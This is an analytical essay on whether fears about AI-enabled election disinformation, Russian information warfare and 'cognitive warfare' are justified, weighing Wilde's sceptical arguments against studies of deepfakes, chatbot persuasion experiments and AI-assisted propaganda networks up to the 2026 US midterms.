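Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters began to receive a phone call in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* puts the number of people called at up to 20,000. State officials denounced the call as a fake the next day. Investigators traced it through phone companies' records, and the man who had made the recording told NBC News that he was hired by Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals. Kramer said he had acted alone, to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

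Biden won easily on write-in votes, though his name was not on the ballot. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, who analysed AI's role in that year's elections with Nathan Sanders, called such incidents significant but apparently not decisive, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*. The case fits Wilde's proposal well, because records, officials and a reporter did what he would want institutions to do. It is weaker evidence that the call was harmless, because some people may have stayed at home, and exposure after the polls close doesn't give them their votes back. A good impressionist could also have recorded the same message without AI.

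The broadest review of that year is by two sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, collected counts of AI-made material from several countries:

| Place | Material examined | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Britain | Viral AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 confirmed cases |
| EU and France | The same, in both elections | 11 cases |
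| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms | Misinformation that fact-checkers had rated | Under 1% |

Simon and Altay explain the low numbers mainly by demand. People who want a damaging story about a politician can already find one, and an old photograph with a false caption is usually good enough. A new fake also has to compete for attention with everything else online, so Simon and Altay regard reach as the main constraint. Who shares a video matters more than how good it looks, so a poor clip from the BBC will persuade more people than a polished one from a stranger. This extends Wilde's argument about propaganda to AI, with much more evidence about AI than he offered in 2024.

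However, the counts include only the fakes that somebody recognised as AI-made, so the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing, along with ordinary text that a model wrote. Wilde can't argue that detection is too unreliable to protect the public and also rely on it to show that AI played only a small part. Most of the figures also come from national contests. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* describes an archive that researchers built partly to capture local races, where fewer journalists are watching and some expected AI to matter more.

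Even if deepfakes make up a small share of all misinformation, a single one could still matter. The case usually cited is an audio clip that spread in Slovakia two days before the 2023 election, in which a pro-European politician seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay reasonably point to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling as likelier causes, but the clip's effect remains unknown.

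They conclude that current evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. They argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse, it would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. I would be a little more cautious about ruling out strong effects, because polls often miss by two or three points for other reasons, which is enough to hide an effect that decides a close election. Their evidence is good against predictions of catastrophe but much less informative about a narrow race.

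### Chatbots that argue

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which people talk to a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations changed opinions more than a written message on the same subject did. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

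In the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues published *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* in Nature. They randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements.

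These results count against the view, which Wilde shares with Mercier, that people are very hard to sway. Participants who heard arguments against their own side changed their views at least somewhat. The results fit better with Wilde's doubts about personal data, since tailoring added so little in the British experiments.

The participants had agreed to have the conversation, usually for money. Simon and Altay raise this objection to earlier experiments of this kind, and it is a good one. People outside a study may never start such a conversation, or may leave as soon as the model annoys them, so a Russian contractor who builds a very persuasive model still has to get Americans to talk to it.

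But people do choose to talk to chatbots. Millions now use them to look up information about elections, Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a voting-rights institute. A company that runs a popular chatbot has little trouble reaching people. A foreign government would have to run such a service itself or get its material into the sources that other people's chatbots consult. So the experiments seem to me more worrying as evidence about the power of AI companies, which Wilde's argument was never designed to address, than about the power of foreign trolls.

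### What propagandists have done with it

The clearest finding from outside the laboratory is that AI makes propagandists more productive. In *Generative Propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, John Mark Dougan's Russia-linked site, which ran the story about Zelensky's yachts. After the site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. When the researchers showed readers articles from before and after the change, the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

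That confirms part of what Goldstein and colleagues forecast, since the site produced more articles without losing quality. It doesn't contradict Wilde, who doubts the effects of disinformation rather than its supply. A survey in which researchers give people the articles can't measure how many would have found the site on their own.

A network that surfaced in 2026 had less trouble finding viewers. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used real influencers' faces, with AI voices and redrawn lips, to deliver divisive scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. Someone outside North America almost certainly runs the network. Between 7 August and mid-November, it posted 3,201 videos that drew 22.1 million views, an average of about 7,000 each.

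This evidence is harder for the sceptics to dismiss than a count of posts, although one person can account for several views and some views may have lasted only a second or two. Simon and Altay argue that AI can improve a fake's quality but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. Stealing the face of someone viewers already like is an attempt to make the source more trustworthy. We can't tell from the view count whether it worked, because views don't measure what people thought afterwards.

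The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is thinner. The figure of more than 110 synthetic videos in The Cipher Brief measures what Iran produced. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article describes old clips circulating alongside the deepfakes, as Simon and Altay would predict, but gives no figures for how many people believed either. Still, war is a harder case for Wilde than an election. A false report of a sunk ship can do harm without changing anyone's political views if an official or a frightened crowd acts on it before it is corrected. Studies of voters' attitudes don't show how often that happens.

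Counts of reported incidents don't help much in answering this question. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) cites a count by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, of 235 election deepfakes that news media had reported in 46 countries, including 87 in the United States. A rise in such counts partly reflects how interested journalists are in the subject.

The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for careful studies of AI's effect on them, and the research so far is not encouraging. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and those relied on one-off experiments in limited settings. The Carnegie group proposed that researchers first ask whether they can reliably identify AI-made content, what they are comparing the present with, how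 self-contained the setting is, and what else could explain a change.

On those terms, "democracy" is nearly impossible to study, but a false message about where or when to vote is much easier to study. Researchers could ask people who had meant to vote what information they consulted and whether it misled them, then count the votes lost. Such a survey would have worked well for the New Hampshire robocall.

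## Should governments treat information as a weapon?

Russian strategists have treated information as a weapon for decades, and the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave them the chance to use it in a major war. Many Western observers expected Russian hackers to do great damage, and the worst forecasts, as the Atlantic Council (2025) recalls, were of a "kill strike" that would plunge Ukraine into darkness at once. No such strike came, though Wilde's first essay on the subject, which War on the Rocks published in July 2022 under the title *Assess Russia's Cyber Performance Without Repeating Its Past Mistakes*, mentions Russian operations to disable satellite communications and to wipe data belonging to Ukrainian state and civic organisations.

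### Why Russia's cyber attacks disappointed

In December 2022 Wilde explained Russian thinking about cyber operations in *Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie paper that draws on three decades of Russian military writing. Russian strategists rarely use the word "cyber" and instead speak of "information confrontation", which covers both hacking and propaganda, in peacetime as well as in war. The concept builds on reflexive control, a Soviet theory that a state can feed an enemy selected information so that he freely chooses to do what harms him. A Russian cyber attack therefore has a psychological purpose at least as much as a technical one.

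Wilde offers three hypotheses about why this approach achieved so little in 2022. One is that the Russian military's Information Operations Troops were too new. Pressure to create such a force grew after the 2008 war with Georgia, when Russian theorists complained that the Georgians had won the world's sympathy. The defence minister acknowledged the force's existence only in 2017. It seems to have concentrated on protecting Russian networks and countering foreign propaganda, so it had little experience of supporting an army with cyberattacks.

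Another hypothesis concerns the two agencies that did have the experience, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They are old rivals and unlikely to cooperate. Both specialise in spying and subversion, which they can pursue for years, whereas an invading army needs a particular network to fail at a particular hour. The FSB may also have wanted to spare infrastructure that Russia would need once it occupied the country.

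The remaining hypothesis is that the Kremlin planned the invasion too secretly and too badly for its forces to carry out information operations properly. In Russian doctrine, these operations matter most just before and after a war begins. Planners are supposed to identify targets, cut the enemy off from outside information, disrupt its banking and subject its people to a propaganda campaign.

All three hypotheses predict the same disappointing result, so we can't use it to choose between them. Wilde also allows for a simpler explanation, that Ukraine had been under this kind of attack since 2013 and had learned to withstand it. He adds that Western warnings in the spring of 2022 may have neutralised two Russian tools for attacking power grids and industrial machinery. If Russia failed because of its own doctrine and bureaucracy, other governments have been too afraid of it, but if Ukraine's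 defences stopped the attacks, those defences were worth the money.

Later evidence partly supports each position. CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, reported that experts still disagreed in November 2023 about how to judge Russia's performance. The Atlantic Council confirms that Moscow coordinated its hacking poorly with its fighting, but gives Ukrainian and NATO defences much of the credit and still regards Russia as a serious cyber threat. Levite's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting*, another Carnegie paper, warns that some of the factors that blunted the attacks on Ukraine may not apply elsewhere.

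Wilde himself went further in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, published in February 2024. Russia had aimed its cyber attacks overwhelmingly at civilian infrastructure, hoping to demoralise Ukraine's people and leaders. Wilde argues that this backfired because Ukrainians rallied in response. In a video from the following month, *Russian Cyber Attacks on Ukrainian Civilians are Backfiring*, he compares the campaign to earlier failures by states to punish a population into submission.

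Russia's war in Ukraine is a good argument against expecting information operations to break a country's will, since the state that believes in them most gained so little from them. But Russia was also bombing the Ukrainians, which gave them every reason to rally. The war is much weaker evidence about voters in Ohio or Bavaria, who would lose little if they tired of supporting Ukraine.

### Information as a substance

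Wilde thinks the idea of an information weapon rests on a confusion about what information is. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to measure information for engineering purposes by reducing it to choices between one and zero, now called bits, and setting aside what a message meant. Some of his contemporaries complained that this left out interpretation and context, but they had no comparable mathematics. Shannon himself warned against a "scientific bandwagon" of applying his theory to psychology and economics.

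In *The Problem With Defining “Disinformation”* (2022), Wilde argues that people who fight disinformation have repeated the mistake. They tend to define the problem by what they can count, such as posts, shares and fake accounts. He borrows the word "disinformationism" from Neville Bolt, a professor of strategic communications in London. Bolt fears that governments will treat disinformation as they treated terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they overlooked local causes and saw a military and ideological enemy everywhere.

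*From Panic to Policy* covers the military side of this history. In the mid-twentieth century, some theorists began to think of information as something like matter or energy, which a state could accumulate and direct at an opponent. Wilde criticizes this view for also treating the people who receive information as objects. A government that thinks this way has adopted Russia's view of persuasion, and will probably conclude that Russia is just better at persuasion and that it needs to catch up. The outlook has some academic standing in Russia. Wilde has written for New Lines Magazine about acmeology, a post-Soviet discipline that models how people reach their full professional potential. Scholars have described it as "a manipulative and mechanistic approach to social reality".

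Wilde also offers an explanation for why democracies are tempted to treat information as a weapon. Political scientists use the term "ontological security" for a state's need to preserve a stable sense of what it is, including its public's routines and national character. Officials remember a time when a few newspapers and broadcasters decided what most people heard. That order is gone, and many find its replacement disorienting. Wilde thinks officials can easily blame foreigners for this and try to restore the old order by intervening in what people read.

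His main example of where this leads is US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and reportedly set up a small network of fake social media profiles to promote its messages. Outsiders easily detected the profiles, and the operation closely resembled the one that had outraged Washington in 2016. Wilde concludes that democracies risk becoming poor imitations of their rivals, and that the countries they want as partners will call them hypocrites.

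The example shows that a democracy can behave like this, but not that fear of Russia made it do so. The Pentagon had similar ambitions long before the troll farm became known. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, created an Office of Strategic Influence after September 2001 and closed it when an unsubstantiated allegation that it would plant false stories abroad caused an uproar.

Even if Wilde's history of the idea is right, a state can object to foreign agents stealing emails or secretly paying politicians, because those acts are wrong whether or not they persuade anyone. Wilde would probably agree, since he accepts that states have reason to be wary of subversion. His argument is strongest against measures that governments justify by the supposed power of messages to persuade.

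### Cognitive warfare

Military writers now often discuss these questions as "cognitive warfare", a contested term for operations meant to influence how a population or its leaders think and decide. Wilde has mostly used other terms, and the phrase appears in none of the publication titles listed up to 2024 in his CV at the Latvian Institute of International Affairs. He criticises the wider habit of treating information as a weapon, so applying that criticism to cognitive warfare is an inference from his work.

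NATO has made the idea official in its cognitive warfare concept. The concept's architect, Krewson (2025), opens *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* with a statement by Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of the alliance's two supreme commanders, that cognitive warfare is "the defining security challenge of our time". The British writer Mason (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, wants cognitive strategy to be central to civilian government as well. He adds his own definition to the roughly 100 he estimates already exist. Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026) adds to the confusion by insisting that cognitive warfare is "the fight itself" rather than something a state does.

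Frank Hoffman makes a more careful case in Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025). Chinese military authors, he notes, describe the mind as a battlefield alongside land, sea and air, and are interested in confusing enemy commanders as well as swaying the public. He concedes that if America's rivals were only trying to manipulate domestic audiences, there would be a strong argument that the term "warfare" over-militarises the problem and distorts the search for solutions. But China and Russia also use military units and target political and military command, so he thinks soldiers need a concept for it. He expects AI to worsen the threat by making convincing fakes cheap to produce and, eventually, through AI with general abilities.

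This is a good answer to Wilde about commanders. Armies have long deceived enemy generals about where an attack will come, often successfully, and studies of voters have no bearing on that. Hoffman is less convincing about the public. He quotes one of Putin's advisers boasting that Russia interferes in people's brains and that they can do nothing about it, but the boast is evidence only of ambition. Taiwan has faced Chinese pressure for longer than almost anyone, and Hoffman himself cites research there that concluded China had not been very effective.

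Matt Armstrong, who writes about American public diplomacy, replies in *“Cognitive Warfare” Fails the Cognitive Test* (2026) that the term "cognitive warfare" adds nothing. He points out that the diplomat George Kennan described the same thing in 1948 as "political warfare", meaning every means short of war by which a nation pursues its aims. Kennan included alliances and economic aid, while Hoffman's definition concentrates on messages. Armstrong also thinks the definition doesn't make clear what an advantage in the "cognitive domain" is for. As an example of someone whose good opinion of America didn't change his behavior, he recalls a bombmaker in Kandahar who said he was building bombs to earn enough money to move his family to the United States.

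That anecdote fits Wilde's argument, since he also thinks that attitudes and behaviour are only loosely connected. But Armstrong believes that the threat is real and that American leaders of both parties have neglected it for decades while spending on conventional military strength, which their adversaries bypass. He and Wilde agree that focusing on messages is a mistake, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about how much governments should do.

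Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer, thinks cognitive warfare may fail inside the Pentagon. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026), he points out that the military can count destroyed missile launchers but can't isolate the effect of a message on an enemy commander's decision. The public also dislikes government deception. In a February 2002 poll, 74% of Americans disapproved of their government using disinformation or false stories. In other polls at the time, only 24% disapproved of attacks on terrorists that were likely to kill civilians. Congress cut the military's budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015, and has now ordered the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and explain how it differs from what the military already does.

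Livieratos wants the military to continue such operations with better organisation, while admitting that it will never measure them precisely. He and Wilde disagree here, because Wilde's warning against assuming that propaganda works also applies to an army's own messages. But without measurements, Wilde can't show that those messages fail.

### AI and data in military decisions

Wilde also expresses doubts about turning people into data when he writes about AI in war rather than propaganda. In Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* (2023), he asks how governments will read each other's intentions once machines make more of the decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he couldn't learn by counting missiles. An AI system finds patterns in past data that its designers chose, and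 a crisis may not fit those patterns.

If an automated air defence system shoots down a foreign aircraft by mistake, the other country has to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Wilde cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of such an error by an AI system than by a person, partly because they want to punish a rival for letting a machine decide to kill. Responsibility is also harder to assign, since designers, operators and regulators all played a part. He concludes that armies that automate more will need more diplomacy, so that rivals can agree in advance on what machines may do and how to interpret their mistakes.

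In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) discuss the choice of targets. Precision weapons made up 8% of American fire in the 1991 Gulf War and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they did not bring the lasting victories their advocates had promised. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde distinguish efficiency (saving time and labour) from efficacy (achieving the aim of the war). They think AI will find more targets faster without showing whether destroying them will end the war, and that officers will come to depend on it because the military rewards what it can count.

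Their history can't show how much the targeting method contributed to those failures. The Taliban could have retaken Afghanistan for many reasons, and a precise weapon may spare civilians even in a losing war. But the 2026 war with Iran gives their distinction some support. American forces used AI-enabled systems to identify and strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Livieratos judged during the campaign that such operations alone could not achieve its political goals.

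Wilde does want the government to do considerably more about the collection and sale of personal data. American Affairs' *Data-Broke* (2025) describes how apps and advertising networks collect Americans' locations and habits, and how brokers sell them to almost anyone. Journalists used such data to study the area around an American military base in Germany that reportedly houses nuclear weapons. Removing names offers little protection, since one study estimated that 15 demographic facts could identify 99.98% of Americans in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

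Wilde argues that the open market in data, which technology companies say the United States needs to win an AI race with China, also lets China buy information about American soldiers and spies. Recent US restrictions focus on sales to adversaries such as China and on large transfers, so buyers can avoid them by using intermediaries or making many small purchases. Wilde therefore wants a federal privacy law that limits data collection in the first place.

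### Trust at home first

For propaganda itself, Wilde's advice in *From Panic to Policy* is mainly domestic. He relies on a survey of 22 democracies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which linked trust in institutions to three things:

- whether people have an equal chance to take part in making policy, including those with less money or education
- whether policymakers respond to their concerns
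- how much corruption and favouritism they see in government, including capture by special interests

He wants leaders to work on these before turning to the military or to controls on what people read. He worries partly that officials who believe foreigners have duped voters will have an excuse to ignore those voters' complaints. He also points out that domestic politicians and media figures have been among the biggest sources of disinformation about recent American elections, and operations against Russian troll farms won't stop them.

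The advice is sensible, but the survey supports only part of it. It shows what correlates with trust in government, but doesn't test whether people who trust their government are harder to fool. Reducing corruption also takes years, so it can't help an official who learns of a forged document a week before a vote. Wilde claims only that his approach is no less likely to work than trying to fix human fallibility through technology.

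Wilde suggests that, in the short term, governments deliberately ignore more propaganda, because public warnings can give a failing campaign the effect it failed to achieve on its own. He also advises officials to assume that even the best-funded propagandists face severe constraints. He is wary of bans and pressure on platforms, because any government agency that tries to clean up public debate has its own political interests, and half the country may see its corrections as censorship.

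Wilde doesn't specify which campaigns officials should ignore. A reasonable rule would be to answer falsehoods that people might act on at once, such as a wrong election date, and to ignore those that merely repeat what their audience already thinks. Somebody would still have to review the material to tell them apart.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The most practical objection to restraint is that it leaves hostile states unopposed, and recent American policy has made this objection more urgent. Hoffman notes that by November 2025 the US government had closed intelligence and law enforcement units that countered foreign influence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once had a centre for this work. Hoffman calls the closures misguided. Armstrong blames them on an administration that doesn't care about the problem, though he considered the units a last line of defence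 that only reacted to attacks.

The closures differ from Wilde's policy, which is for governments to publicise and intervene less, not to know less. Both selective ignoring and the role he proposed for the intelligence agencies in 2020 depend on having people assigned to study foreign campaigns. An official who has stopped watching a campaign won't notice when it changes from recycled rumours to stolen documents.

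In March 2026, the State Department ordered American embassies and consulates to "launch coordinated campaigns against foreign propaganda". RealClearBooks' *The Information State Isn’t Going Away* summarises The Guardian's report of the cable, in which Marco Rubio recommended working with the military's psychological operations unit and using Elon Musk's platform X. The order came during the war with Iran, when fabricated footage was circulating widely, and a government at war has good reason to correct false reports about its own forces.

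This is not Wilde's policy either. He doesn't object in principle to a diplomat openly rebutting a false story under his own name, though he might doubt that the story was worth the attention. But psychological operations units sometimes work covertly, and Wilde cites Central Command's fake profiles as an example of what can result. The cable also concerns audiences abroad, so it doesn't replace the offices that used to watch for foreign campaigns aimed at Americans.
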